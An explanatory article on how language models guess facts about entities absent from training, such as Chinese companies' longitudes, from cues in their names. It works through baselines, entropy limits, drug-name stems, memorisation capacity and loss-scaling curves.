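# How language models predict facts about unseen entities from their names

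## What does it mean to predict a fact about an entity never seen in training?

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how text continues. It picks up facts as it learns and can later repeat many of them. It can also sometimes give a correct or nearly correct fact about a company, person or place that its training text never mentioned, because names and facts are statistically related. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on facts about Chinese companies and then tested them on companies they had left out. One of these was Zhangjiajie Changtu Construction Co., Ltd. The model gave its longitude as 110.4939900034971. The true figure is 110.490945197, so the answer was about 300 metres too far east.

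This company was not in the model's training data. The data did include Zhangjiajie Natural Agriculture Development Co., Ltd., whose longitude, 110.4939900034971, is the number the model produced. Zhangjiajie is a city in Hunan province, and companies with the city in their name tend to be there. The model gave the same number for two other companies that were not in its training data. For Zhangjiajie Yiming Life Supermarket, it was off by a little over a kilometre. For Zhangjiajie Jiahao Construction Engineering, it was right to the thirteenth decimal, presumably because the two firms share an address or because the database uses the same point for addresses it cannot locate exactly. Answers like these are called name-based predictions because they rest on the entity's name and not on a stored fact about the entity. The part of the name that shifts the probabilities, here "Zhangjiajie",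 is called a cue.

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) found in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* that BERT, which Google had released in 2018, completed sentences such as "Dante was born in ..." about as well as a system built to extract facts from text. They proposed that language models might become an alternative to databases of facts. Later that year, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) objected in *E-BERT* that BERT was often guessing from the name. For example, it gave Italian as the native language of Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding surname.

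### From a name to an answer

Before a model processes a name, a tokeniser cuts the name into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. BERT's tokeniser splits "Jean Marais", the name of another French actor, into "Jean", "Mara" and "is". In the company data of Lu and colleagues, a name averages about 13 tokens and a longitude about 15. Each token on the list has its own vector, a row of numbers that training adjusts. The network uses the vectors of the tokens so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. (BERT instead fills gaps anywhere in a sentence.) Even if a company never occurred in training, most of the tokens in its name did, so the model can use whatever it learned about "Zhangjiajie" for any company with that word in its name.

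A long value comes out one token at a time. If x stands for the name and the question, and the value v has n tokens, its probability is a product:

P(v | x) = P(v₁ | x) × P(v₂ | x, v₁) × … × P(vₙ | x, v₁, …, vₙ₋₁)

Long values are hard to predict exactly because every token must be right. If each token of a fifteen-token longitude has probability 0.95, the whole longitude has a probability of only about 0.46. The name also helps more with some tokens than with others. "Zhangjiajie" identifies the city, which more or less determines the opening digits, 110.4, but the later digits depend on the street, and "Zhangjiajie" gives no information about that.

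An entity is a thing that a fact is about. An attribute is a property, such as longitude or place of birth, and a value is what that property is for a given entity. A fact triple lists the three in order, as in (Zhangjiajie Changtu Construction, longitude, 110.490945197). Petroni and colleagues call the same three parts subject, relation and object, and Lu and colleagues call them key, attribute and value.

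To train a model on a triple, Lu and colleagues put the company and the attribute into a fixed sentence ("In the company information table, the 'Longitude' of the company ... is:") and adjust the network's parameters to make the true value more probable. The triples used this way are the training data. A held-out entity is one with no facts in the training data, and its facts are used as test data. The memorisation rate is the share of training facts that the model reproduces exactly, and generalisation accuracy is the share of facts about held-out entities that it gets exactly right. A lookup table would score 100% on the training facts and zero on the test facts. The simple rule "if the name contains Zhangjiajie, answer 110.4939900034971" would score one out of three on the test companies above, since exact matching counts any miss as wrong, whether it is 300 metres or 3,000 kilometres.

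A model can answer correctly about a held-out entity without using its name. If most companies in a table are limited companies, a model that always answers "limited company" will usually be right. The accuracy of this policy is called the majority-value baseline, and it can be high. On 41 kinds of fact from the public database Wikidata, Petroni and colleagues found that always choosing the most common answer for each kind was right 22% of the time, compared with 32% for the larger version of BERT. Only accuracy above the baseline can be attributed to the name or to memory.

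### Three senses of "unseen"

Researchers call a fact or an entity "unseen" in three different situations: the entity never occurred in the training data, the entity occurred but this fact about it did not, or someone invented the name for the test.

Changtu Construction is an absent entity. Lu and colleagues could be confident of that because they mostly trained their models from random starting values on only their own table. Most models that people use start with pretraining, a long first round of training on general text, much of it from the web, which makes it very hard to establish that an entity is absent.

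One obstacle to checking whether a model saw an entity in training is that developers often keep their data secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, found that training data is among the topics companies disclose least about, and that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Published data is hard to search because of its size, though less so than before. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that searches several trillion tokens of training text within seconds and shows where passages of a model's output occur in it. However, it finds only verbatim matches, so a search for an entity's full name can miss texts that are about the entity but don't contain that name.

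Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) show how often that happens in *LMEnt*, where they labelled the mentions of more than seven million entities in English Wikipedia. In their example, articles also call the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, "Buffalo", "The Bills" or "the team". A search for the full name tends to miss those passages, while a search for the short forms brings in passages about the city of Buffalo. Software that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to helped identify 310 million of the roughly 400 million mentions in their corpus. Their index, which looks up entities by identity, outperformed string search for between 66% and 80% of entities. As searches returned more passages, the share of results that were about the entity fell as low as 27% for string search but stayed above 97% for their index. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools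 for Social Science Research* (2026) treats the same variety as an advantage, because a model trained on text that names an entity in many ways should be able to match records that share few or no characters.

In a test of name-based prediction, missing a mention of an entity in the training data does more harm than finding a false match. If a search confuses the team with the city, the researcher only loses a usable test case. But if it misses "the team", the researcher concludes that the entity is absent when it appears in the training data, and mistakes a remembered fact for an inference. Namesakes also complicate the test, because a model asked about an obscure person may repeat a fact about a better-known person with the same name.

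The company experiments have a small version of this problem. Accuracy on held-out companies rose from 30.4% to 32.6% when Lu and colleagues started from a pretrained model instead of random values, and this comparison doesn't show why. Pretraining may have taught the model more about Chinese place names and business terms, which would make it better at using the cues in names. But the facts are publicly available on an official website, so the pretraining data may also have included some of the "unseen" companies.

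*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a drastic way to keep a model from learning to associate facts with names. The method replaces the names of people, places and events in the pretraining text with placeholders, then trains a model from scratch on the result. It also replaces the names in the questions put to the model. This suits the method's purpose of making models rely on supplied evidence, but it also removes the cues in names that a model could use to predict facts about an unseen entity.

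Predicting an unstated fact is different because the model may have read a great deal about the entity. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) gives the example of a woman called Mary. The training text describes her childhood in France, her French schools and her books in French, but never mentions her native language. A model should still answer French, and these details would be equally good evidence if every text had referred to her by a serial number. The prediction about Changtu Construction, however, depends on its name and would fail if a serial number replaced it. Many real cases fall between these two, because the model has a few facts about a person as well as a name.

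A "held-out" entity may still be one the model saw in pretraining. Mehri and Schütze gave each continent an arbitrary animal, so that every place in Europe had, say, the crab as its emblem. They then fine-tuned pretrained models (trained them further on a small, specific set of examples) on the emblems of some places and asked about others. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris may answer "crab" for Munich, which is a held-out subject in this experiment. Munich's emblem is new to the model, but Munich is not, so the model can connect it with Paris through what it has already stored about both.

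Using invented names avoids the need to prove that a real entity is missing from the training data. Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT propose names, looked each one up with a tool that counts exact word sequences in large text collections, and kept only those with no occurrences. This is good evidence that the names are new, but not proof, because a model may have been trained on text outside those collections. Even a name that is new as a whole has familiar pieces, which may suggest a country or a language.

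Another, more basic limitation of invented names is that an invented person has no nationality, so no answer about their nationality can be correct. An invented name can show which value a model leans towards and how strongly. Testing whether that tendency leads to true answers requires real entities, unless the researchers assign the invented entity a value themselves.

### Other things called generalisation

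Generalisation over facts can also refer to several other abilities. One is coping with a change of wording, as when a model that learned from "The author of *Emma* is Jane Austen" can answer "Who wrote *Emma*?" The fact itself was in the training data. Another is deduction. If John lives in Tokyo, Tokyo is in Japan and people in Japan speak Japanese, then people speak Japanese where John lives. A model may fail to draw that conclusion, but it must be true if the premises are. Mehri and Schütze distinguish both abilities from statistical generalisation of facts, where the model applies a rule that usually holds and sometimes fails. They classify the work of Lu and colleagues as statistical generalisation, and name-based prediction belongs there too, as the case in which the name is the only evidence. The Zhangjiajie companies follow a rule of this sort, which puts all of them in roughly the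 right place but only one in exactly the right place.

Retrieving memorised facts is the easiest of these abilities to mistake for name-based prediction, because the experiments can look nearly identical. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) tests a model on facts about invented entities that it had memorised earlier. The paper calls these "unseen facts", so its reported accuracy of 0.76 could be misread as a measure of how well the model infers facts from names.

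Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 100 entities for each of five relations, such as "capital" and "author", and paired each entity with a value. The fictional country Kalindor, for example, got the real Polish town of Nowy Targ as its capital. In the first phase of training, the model saw all 100 pairs twenty times, with a meaningless new token between entity and value in place of a phrase like "has as its capital". In the second phase it saw 50 of the same pairs once more, this time in an ordinary sentence ("The capital of Kalindor is ..."). It was then tested on the other 50. These were unseen only in the second phase, since the model had seen each of them twenty times in the first. From the second phase it learned that the meaningless token meant "capital", so Mehri and Schütze class this result as closer to linguistic generalisation than to generalisation over facts.

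A control experiment supports that reading. When Wu and colleagues left the token out of the first phase, so that the model memorised bare pairs of names, the second phase did not improve its performance on reworded questions. The names could hardly have helped, since they were paired at random and nothing about "Kalindor" suggests Nowy Targ. Before this training, the same model picked the right value from 100 candidates between 1% and 5% of the time, depending on the wording, while random guessing would give 1%. If the 50 test facts had been missing from the first phase as well, its score on them should have stayed close to that level.

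## How much can a name reveal about an attribute?

People who name real things usually know something about them, so the names can contain cues. Parents tend to choose names that are common where they live, and shopkeepers often put their trade in the name of the shop. By contrast, nothing in the invented name "Kalindor" hints at the place's capital. How much names reveal about an attribute depends on how often they contain a cue to it and how reliable that cue is.

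### Kinds of cue

Some names contain the attribute's value. Apple makes the Apple Watch, and the Australian Senate belongs to Australia. Poerner and colleagues found the answer inside the name in 12% of all questions in a test of BERT, and in 81% of those about a product's manufacturer. They removed questions with the answer in the name to make the test harder.

A word for a category is a less precise cue. One attribute in the company table of Lu and colleagues is registered capital, the sum that a company's owners commit to put into it, which is a power of ten in their examples. The training data included Jishou City Fruit Shop, with a capital of ¥10,000. The model predicted the same figure for two held-out fruit shops in other cities, which was right for one and ten times too low for the other. It predicted ¥100 million for two held-out finance and investment companies, which was also right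 for one and ten times too low for the other. The words "fruit shop" and "investment" therefore indicated very different scales of capital, but not the exact power of ten.

The legal form of a company is easier to predict from its name. The model correctly classed "Hunan Zhongtie Travel Agency Co., Ltd. Lusong Branch" as a branch of a limited company and "Changsha Tongshan Department Store" as a sole proprietorship. The useful cue in the second name is probably the absence of "Co., Ltd.". Lu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate such cues, so the cases don't show how often the cues work.

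A place word in a company's name, such as "Zhangjiajie", can be a cue to several attributes. The same table records each company's latitude, district code and registration office, all of which depend on where the company is.

Generic drug names contain deliberate cues. The World Health Organization (WHO) selects about 160 new names a year and, where it can, builds each one around a stem, a group of letters shared by drugs that act in similar ways. According to WHO's *Guidance on the use of international nonproprietary names (INNs) for pharmaceutical substances* (2017), the stem lets a doctor or pharmacist recognise the group a drug belongs to. For example, names of beta blockers, which block some of the body's adrenaline receptors, end in -olol, and names of iodine-containing contrast media begin with io-.

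WHO's official list, *The use of stems in the selection of International Nonproprietary Names (INN)* (2013), also includes names that don't follow the system. Under -olol it has more than 90 beta blockers and one exception, the anabolic steroid stanozolol, so answering "beta blocker" for every name there would be right about 99% of the time. Many names that could have had -orex, the stem for appetite suppressants, lack it. WHO lists 23 appetite suppressants with it and 25 related drugs without it, including amfetamine.

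Sometimes a longer cue corrects a wrong prediction based on a shorter one. The list has 21 anti-ulcer drugs ending in -prazole, such as omeprazole, and nine psychiatric drugs ending in -piprazole, such as aripiprazole. A predictor that looked only at the last seven letters and always answered "anti-ulcer" would be right for 21 of the 30, or 70%. With two more letters, it would be right for all 30. WHO now discourages new names ending in -piprazole because of this overlap.

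Bryan, Aronson and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature*, checked a random sample of 71 generic names against WHO's list and found that 28 were either not on it or listed there as lacking the preferred stem. They inferred that up to 40% of all generic names may lack the preferred or correct stem. Because the sample is small, the margin of error is about eleven percentage points either way.

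Many personal names are more common in some populations than in others, although there is no official list of stems for them. Poerner and colleagues tested BERT on each part of a person's name separately, using sentences such as "Nilsson is a common name in the following language: ...". For Tommy Nilsson, whose native language is Swedish, BERT ranked Swedish first for the surname but not among its top three answers for "Tommy". For Harumi Inoue, a Japanese citizen, BERT's answers included Japan for the first name but not for the surname. Inoue is one of the most common surnames in Japan, so BERT had either not learned the association or not learned it in a form that this question could bring out.

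### The limits for any predictor

A better model might have made use of "Inoue", but no model can extract more information from a name than the name contains. Suppose a predictor sees only an entity's name, N, and has to predict the attribute's value, V. P(v | n) is the probability that a new entity with the name n has the value v. We specify a new entity because each full name in a finished register may belong to a single company, which would make each of these probabilities 0 or 1. For a new entity, the predictor has to rely on what the name has in common with other names.

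The best a predictor can do for accuracy is to give the most probable value for each name. It will then be right as often as that value is true, and averaging over all names gives the limit:

best accuracy = Σₙ P(n) × maxᵥ P(v | n)

The best accuracy achievable from a name is never lower than the majority-value baseline, since a predictor can always ignore the name. It can equal the baseline even when names are informative. Suppose 90% of companies are limited companies, and the word "shop" in a name lowers that to 60%. The best guess for a shop is still "limited company", so the word doesn't improve accuracy.

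Log loss does register such a shift, because it depends on how much probability the predictor gave to the true value. If that probability is q, the loss is −log₂ q, measured in bits. It is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for a half and 3.32 bits for a tenth. Training of the kind that Lu and colleagues used lowers this loss. A predictor reaches the lowest expected loss by giving every value exactly the probability it has for that name. What remains is the uncertainty about the value that is left once the name is known, which is called the conditional entropy:

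H(V | N) = −Σₙ P(n) Σᵥ P(v | n) log₂ P(v | n)

Without the name, the lowest expected loss is the ordinary entropy, H(V) = −Σᵥ P(v) log₂ P(v). The difference between the two is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the name reduces the uncertainty:

I(V; N) = H(V) − H(V | N)

It is zero when names and values are independent, as with Kalindor, and it can't be negative.

Nobody can calculate these limits exactly, because the true probabilities for real names are unknown, but tests on held-out entities put bounds on them. Apart from sampling error, the best possible accuracy is at least that of any model that uses only the name, and the conditional entropy is at most that model's average loss.

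### An example with ten provinces

In an invented country, companies are spread evenly over ten provinces. Sixty percent of company names contain a word that indicates a province, and 95% of those companies are in that province. The other 5% are spread evenly over the other nine provinces. The remaining 40% of names contain no clue to the province.

Without names, any guess is right 10% of the time, and the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. For a name with a province word, the remaining uncertainty is

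−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ (0.05 / 9) = 0.070 + 0.375 = 0.445 bits.

For a name without one, it is still 3.32 bits. Weighting the two groups by their shares gives the limits for all names:

| Names | Share | Best accuracy | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a province word | 60% | 95% | 0.445 bits |
| Without a province word | 40% | 10% | 3.322 bits |
| All | 100% | 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 61% | 0.6 × 0.445 + 0.4 × 3.322 ≈ 1.60 bits |

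Names therefore raise the best accuracy from 10% to 61%, and they supply about 1.73 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the province.

The 61% average is far from the accuracy for either group of names. A predictor that answered only when the name contained a province word would be right 95% of the time but would leave 40% of the questions unanswered. Lu and colleagues suggest relying on generalisation only for the types of fact where it works well. In this example, a predictor could apply the same approach to individual names.

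Two models can also have the same accuracy and very different losses. Suppose that when a name has no cue, a model gives one province a probability of 91% and each of the others 1%. It will be right 10% of the time, as any guess would be, but its expected loss on such names is about 6 bits instead of 3.32. Its accuracy over all names is still 61%, while its average loss rises from 1.60 to 2.66 bits. A test that counts only right answers would not detect this overconfidence.

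### When two cues disagree

Many names contain more than one cue, and the cues may point to different values. The French actor Daniel Ceccaldi, for example, has a first name that is common in France but an Italian-sounding surname. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the two. If f is the first name and s the surname, then

P(v | f, s) ∝ P(v) × P(f | v) × P(s | v)

Each language's probability is the product of three numbers, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one: how common the language is, how common the first name is among its speakers, and how common the surname is among them. Methods that estimate a person's race from a surname and a neighbourhood use the same kind of multiplication.

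Suppose, using invented numbers, that Daniel Ceccaldi speaks either French or Italian, and that the two are equally likely before considering his name. Suppose also that "Daniel" is four times as common among French speakers as among Italian speakers, who more often use "Daniele", and that "Ceccaldi" is ten times as common among Italian speakers. The odds of French against Italian are then 1 × 4 × 1/10 = 0.4, so the probability of French is 29%. But if the name comes from a list of actors with five French speakers for every Italian speaker, the odds are 5 × 4 × 1/10 = 2 and the probability of French is 67%, so the best answer changes from Italian to French.

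The formula assumes that first names and surnames are independent among speakers of the same language, so that French speakers with the surname Ceccaldi are called Daniel as often as other French speakers are. If French families with Italian surnames prefer Italian first names, the factor of four for "Daniel" is too high. A model could avoid the assumption by learning from full names, but most full names are too rare for it to learn much about them.

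Assuming that cues are independent does more harm when two cues go wrong for the same reason. Suppose a company's name contains both a province word and the name of a city in that province, and each is right 95% of the time. If their errors were independent, multiplying the evidence would correctly give a 99.97% probability that the company is in that province. But if all the errors come from companies that moved and kept their old names, both cues are wrong together, and the true probability is still 95%.

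### Why the answer depends on grain

How predictable an attribute is also depends on its grain, meaning how finely its values are divided. Suppose that each of the ten provinces has 1,000 equally likely sites for a company, and that names contain no cue to the site within a province. There are now 10,000 possible values. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the name has two parts:

H(site | N) = H(province | N) + H(site | province, N) = 1.60 + 9.97 ≈ 11.56 bits

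The name still supplies 1.73 bits, but the total is now 13.29 bits, and the best accuracy falls from 61% to 0.061%.

A longitude to six decimals is even finer, since the sixth decimal corresponds to about ten centimetres at Zhangjiajie's latitude. If the test had accepted any answer within two kilometres, Lu and colleagues' model would have been right about all three held-out Zhangjiajie companies instead of one. Similarly, two of its four answers for registered capital were exact, and all four were within a factor of ten. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't know the exact value could give a rough range, which would often be true and useful.

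However, coarser values are also easier to guess without the name. A coin toss would be right half the time about whether a company is in the northern five provinces or the southern five. An accuracy of 61% would be poor for that question, but it is the best possible for the ten provinces. Accuracies at different levels of detail therefore mean little without their baselines.

The ending of a drug's name can also reveal the drug's type at different levels of detail. In an example from Bryan and colleagues, the ending -ast in "montelukast" marks a drug for asthma or allergies. The longer ending -lukast narrows this to drugs that block the receptors for leukotrienes, substances involved in asthma, but neither ending indicates the dose.

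### Where and when a cue holds

These probabilities apply to a particular population at a particular time. Suppose that companies in the ten provinces start moving more often but keep their names, so that a province word is right only 70% of the time. The best accuracy on names with a province word falls from 95% to 70%, and the lowest expected loss rises from 0.445 to 1.83 bits. A model that learned from the old register would still give the province in the name a probability of 95%, so its expected loss would be 2.30 bits, above the new minimum. The names would look the same as before.

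The names of antibody drugs have changed in a similar way. Many end in -mab, and in older names the letters before that ending show the antibody's source. The -u- in "adalimumab", for example, means it is fully human. *Nomenclature of therapies in inflammatory bowel disease*, a 2026 review, reports that advances in engineering meant these letters no longer necessarily matched how an antibody was made, and that some manufacturers allegedly designed antibodies to qualify for -u- or -zu-, which sounded better to the market.

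WHO's *New INN monoclonal antibody (mAb) nomenclature scheme (May 2022)* (2022) later replaced -mab with four endings for new names: -tug for whole antibodies with an unmodified constant region (the part that does not bind the target), -bart for those with an engineered constant region, -ment for fragments, and -mig for antibodies that recognise more than one target. A model whose training text stopped in 2021 would have had little chance to learn that -tug marks an antibody. It might also have learned that a drug without -mab in its name is probably not an antibody, which would mislead it about antibodies named under the new scheme.

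WHO is still revising the stems. The counts for -olol and -prazole come from its 2013 list, which a 2024 edition replaced. WHO's *INN Stem Book Addendum 202602-2024* (2026) amends the 2024 edition.

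## What happens when a model is trained on some entities and tested on others?

The Zhangjiajie examples come from the 2024 paper by Lu and colleagues, which is mainly about how many facts a model can memorise. It covers held-out companies in one short section and three appendices.

### The company experiments

INTSIG, a commercial data company, supplied the table. It has 10 million rows, one for each company, with one column for the company's name and 21 for its attributes. Lu and colleagues used the same sentence template for an attribute in both training and testing, so the model was never tested on new wording.

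The models had between 20 million and 500 million parameters and followed the design of Alibaba's Qwen language models. For the main test of generalisation, Lu and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model on 10 million facts. If they included all 21 facts about each company, as in their experiments on memory capacity, the training data covered about 476,000 companies, or just under 5% of the table.

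Most of this model's parameters are token vectors. Its tokeniser has about 152,000 tokens, each with a vector of 256 numbers, which makes 38.9 million parameters. The other 5.1 million, the non-embedding parameters, are in the layers that combine the tokens of a name and compute an answer.

### Which attributes the model could predict

Lu and colleagues show the memorisation rate and generalisation accuracy for each attribute in a bar chart, without exact figures. They report that accuracy on held-out companies was above zero for most attributes. The table below follows the chart's order, which appears to run from the hardest attribute to the easiest, and groups related attributes in one row. The last column is a judgement, not a measurement, of what a company's name could reveal.

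| Attributes, from hardest to easiest | Example | Average tokens | Likely cue in the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, organisation and registration numbers | 707414389 | 6.5 to 14.5 | At most the district, which sets some digits in two of the three |
| Legal representative | Lidong Zhang | 2.7 | Rarely any |
| Start of business term, incorporation date, founding date | 2003.11.2 | 8.7 to 10.0 | Weak hints of the period |
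| Longitude and latitude, each from two sources | 116.497976 | 8.9 to 15.1 | City or district |
| Registered capital | ¥100,000 | 4.2 | Line of business |
| Registration office, district code | 430182 | 6.0 to 6.1 | City or district |
| Legal form and its code | Co., Ltd. | 4.0 to 7.6 | Often part of the name |
| Status and its code | Open | 4.0 to 7.5 | Hardly any |
| Representative's title and its code | Executive Director | 1.7 to 6.6 | Perhaps the legal form |
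| Type of representative | Individual | 1.0 | Hardly any |

The length of a value doesn't explain this order. The legal representative's name averages only 2.7 tokens but is among the hardest, while the legal form averages 7.6 and is among the easiest. A smaller model, with 30 million parameters, produced the same order except that the founding date and the incorporation date swapped places.

In the appendix's examples of longitude and registered capital, every answer, right or wrong, was the value of a similar company in the training data. For the Zhangjiajie companies, a longitude between those of the city's known companies might have been closer on average, but it would almost never have been exactly right. Copying a known company's longitude has some chance of being exactly right, especially if several companies share an address.

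The appendix also lists seven held-out companies whose legal forms the model predicted correctly. Three are limited companies, two are branches and two are sole proprietorships, so always answering "limited company" would have been right for only three. The names evidently helped in these hand-picked cases.

Lu and colleagues compared random and pretrained starting values using their largest model and 4.3 million facts. Both versions memorised 100% of the training facts. On held-out companies, accuracy was 30.43% with random starting values and 32.64% with pretrained ones. If every attribute counted equally, that would be about 6.4 and 6.9 correct facts out of 21 for each company. The paper gives one figure for each version, with no repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

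### Is the name responsible?

The attributes that the 44-million-parameter model memorised best were also the ones it predicted best for held-out companies. Lu and colleagues infer that memorisation and generalisation both depend on how strongly a company's name correlates with the attribute's value. They argue that a strong correlation lets a model learn many facts together, but if the correlation is weak, the model has to memorise each fact separately and can't predict new ones.

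The easiest attributes in the table are a problem for this inference, because a company's name provides little information about several of them. Most companies in a register may well be open, for example, and most legal representatives may be of the same type. A model that always gave the most common value would then do well on both training and held-out companies without using the name. Neither the main text nor the appendices give a majority-value baseline for any attribute, so readers can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from giving the most common value.

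An attribute is easy to memorise and predict when little uncertainty about its value remains once the name is known, either because names are informative or because the value hardly varies. Suppose that in the invented country with ten provinces, 95% of companies are open and 5% have closed, whatever their names. A company's status then has only 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and always answering "open" is right 95% of the time. The province still has 1.60 bits of uncertainty once the name is known, and the best possible accuracy is 61%. Status is therefore easier to memorise and predict, even though names provide 1.73 bits of information about the province and none about the status.

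Always guessing the most common value for each attribute could account for most of the overall accuracy of about 30%. The seven easiest attributes are the legal form, the status, the representative's title, the codes for these three, and the type of representative. If the most common value of each covered 80% of companies, a model that ignored names and guessed those values would get an average of 5.6 of the 21 facts right, or 27%. The 80% is hypothetical because the paper doesn't report how common these values are.

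The link between memorisation and generalisation also rests on fewer than 21 independent comparisons, because some of the 21 attributes overlap. The legal form and its code record the same thing in words and in digits, and the table has two longitudes for each company. Grouping such attributes leaves about ten groups. Lu and colleagues found that a model memorised correlated attributes of the same companies better together than separately.

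Names must still matter for some attributes. Companies are spread over too many longitudes for one default to be right often, and the model's answers for Zhangjiajie clearly followed the city in the name. Researchers could measure how much names contribute by shuffling them among the companies before training. Each value would remain as common as before, so any accuracy that remained after shuffling would come from defaults, and the rest of the original accuracy would be due to names.

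### More facts than the model can store

Another, partly mechanical cause of the link between memorisation and generalisation is that the model was too small to store 10 million separate facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that models can store two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 5.1 million parameters could store about one bit per fact. The token vectors can hold information too, so this calculation alone doesn't prove that the model was too small.

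Lu and colleagues measured a model's capacity more directly, as the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still reproduce at least 95% of them. The capacity of the model with 44 million parameters rose with the number of passes through the training data (epochs) and levelled off at under 800,000 facts after about 1,000 epochs. When they exceeded the estimated limit by 10%, the model still failed after 3,000 epochs. The generalisation experiment used 10 million facts, more than twelve times this model's capacity.

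When Lu and colleagues trained models of 20 to 44 million parameters on up to 10 million facts, the memorisation rate stayed at roughly 40% or more. At 10 million facts, that is about 4 million correct answers, five times as many facts as the largest of these models could store. An overloaded model may mostly store facts that take up little space, but a pattern already comes close to predicting most of those. Many of the "memorised" answers must therefore have come from patterns, whether cues in names or common values.

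A simple formula shows how this produces the link. Suppose that patterns give the right value for a share g of an attribute's facts, for training companies and held-out companies alike. If the model also stores a share s of the remaining training facts individually, its memorisation rate m is

m = g + (1 − g) × s

Generalisation accuracy equals g. When s is 10%, an attribute with a generalisation accuracy of 5% has a memorisation rate of 14.5%, and one with an accuracy of 90% has a memorisation rate of 91%. The two measures rise together because every correct answer from a pattern counts towards both. When s is 100%, both attributes have a memorisation rate of 100%, whatever their generalisation accuracy.

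The model with 0.5 billion parameters memorised all 4.3 million of its training facts, including credit numbers, but was right about only 30% of the facts about held-out companies. Its final memorisation rate was the same for every attribute, so it couldn't indicate which attributes the model would predict well. The model might still have learned the predictable attributes sooner, but the paper doesn't report its progress by attribute.

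The formula is simplest if s is the same for every attribute, which is unlikely. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues trained a model on an easy and a hard attribute together, and compared it with two models half its size, each trained on one of the attributes. The larger model memorised more of the hard facts and fewer of the easy ones. Such a shift would weaken the link.

The limit is open to dispute. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that Lu and colleagues underestimated how much capacity grows with model size, because they used only 50 to 200 epochs of training and limited tuning. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues trained small models on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times. The number of facts a one-layer model could memorise grew exponentially with its width, the length of the vectors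 it works with. The company model has a width of 256, so by this result it might seem to have room for far more than 800,000 facts.

This doesn't carry over easily to company names. Basareh and colleagues gave every entity its own token, so the number of token vectors grows with the number of facts, and they left these vectors out when counting the model's size. Company names share a fixed list of tokens, so the model must also recognize each combination of tokens. The company model's capacity was also measured over 1,000 epochs or more, not 50 to 200. Better tuning might have raised that capacity, but it would have had to increase more than twelvefold for the model to store every fact individually.

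A cleaner test would measure memorisation only on facts that patterns can't predict. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) does this in a mathematical model of learning. Most training examples get a label from a hidden rule, and the rest get a random label that the learner has to memorise. The learner isn't told which is which. Memorisation error counts mistakes on the randomly labelled training examples, and generalisation error counts mistakes in applying the rule to new examples.

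Using the rule and recalling the random labels can then conflict. For many of the simple learners that Farné and colleagues analysed, penalising large weights improved use of the rule but worsened recall of the random labels. This conflict was much weaker in deeper networks in an image-classification experiment. The link in the company data concerns different attributes within one model, so it doesn't imply that a model that memorises more will also generalise better.

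*Too Big to Think* (2025) reports an example of the opposite from experiments with very small models. A model with 1,460 parameters solved four held-out arithmetic problems involving 5 and 7 in all 40 attempts but failed to memorise a list of capital cities. Larger models memorised the capitals but failed all 40 attempts at the held-out problems. Four problems are weak evidence, and arithmetic follows an exact rule, unlike the relation between names and facts.

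### How the loss falls with more facts

Lu and colleagues also measured how the loss on held-out companies changed as they added training facts. They fitted a power law,

L(D) = D_c × D^α

where L is the test loss, D is the number of training facts, and D_c and α are constants. Since the loss falls, α must be negative. Every doubling of the data then reduces the loss by the same percentage. They found this pattern in models with 44 million and 97 million parameters, for up to about 12 million facts, and noted that the loss in ordinary pretraining behaves similarly. One likely reason for the diminishing returns is that a model sees common place names and business terms early on, while further data mostly adds rarer ones.

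A pure power law can't hold indefinitely, because it approaches zero and the expected loss can't go below the conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains once the name is known. A more realistic curve levels off at some floor. The two can be hard to tell apart over the range that an experiment covers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the true loss is 0.6 + 1.4 × D^−0.3, with D in millions of facts, and a researcher draws a pure power law through its values at 1 million and 12 million:

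| Training facts | Loss with a floor of 0.6 | Pure power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 million | 1.61 | 1.63 |
| 12 million | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 210 million | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 10 billion | 0.69 | 0.37 |

At 3 million facts, the curves differ by less than 2%. At 210 million, about the number of facts in the whole company table, the pure power law predicts a loss that is noticeably too low. At about 680 million, its prediction falls below the floor, the lowest loss any model could achieve.

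Different attributes also have different floors. The floor for the legal form may be close to zero, since the name often contains it. The floor for the organisation number must be high, since knowing other companies' numbers barely helps predict a new one. The average loss is therefore a poor guide to how much predictions of any one attribute could still improve. A model of fixed size may also stop improving before it reaches the floor, because it lacks the capacity to learn more cues.

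### Later experiments with held-out entities

Half a billion parameters was small for a language model even in 2024. Researchers have since tested larger models on held-out facts, but these models have usually been pretrained, which makes it harder to tell whether a model predicted a fact or memorized it during pretraining.

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the identifiers of 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes and their products do, and held out another 400. The identifier for "mitochondrion", for example, is GO:0005739. The model could already produce 21 of the held-out identifiers. Of the other 379, it correctly produced about 22 (5.8%) after at least one of the 20 training epochs.

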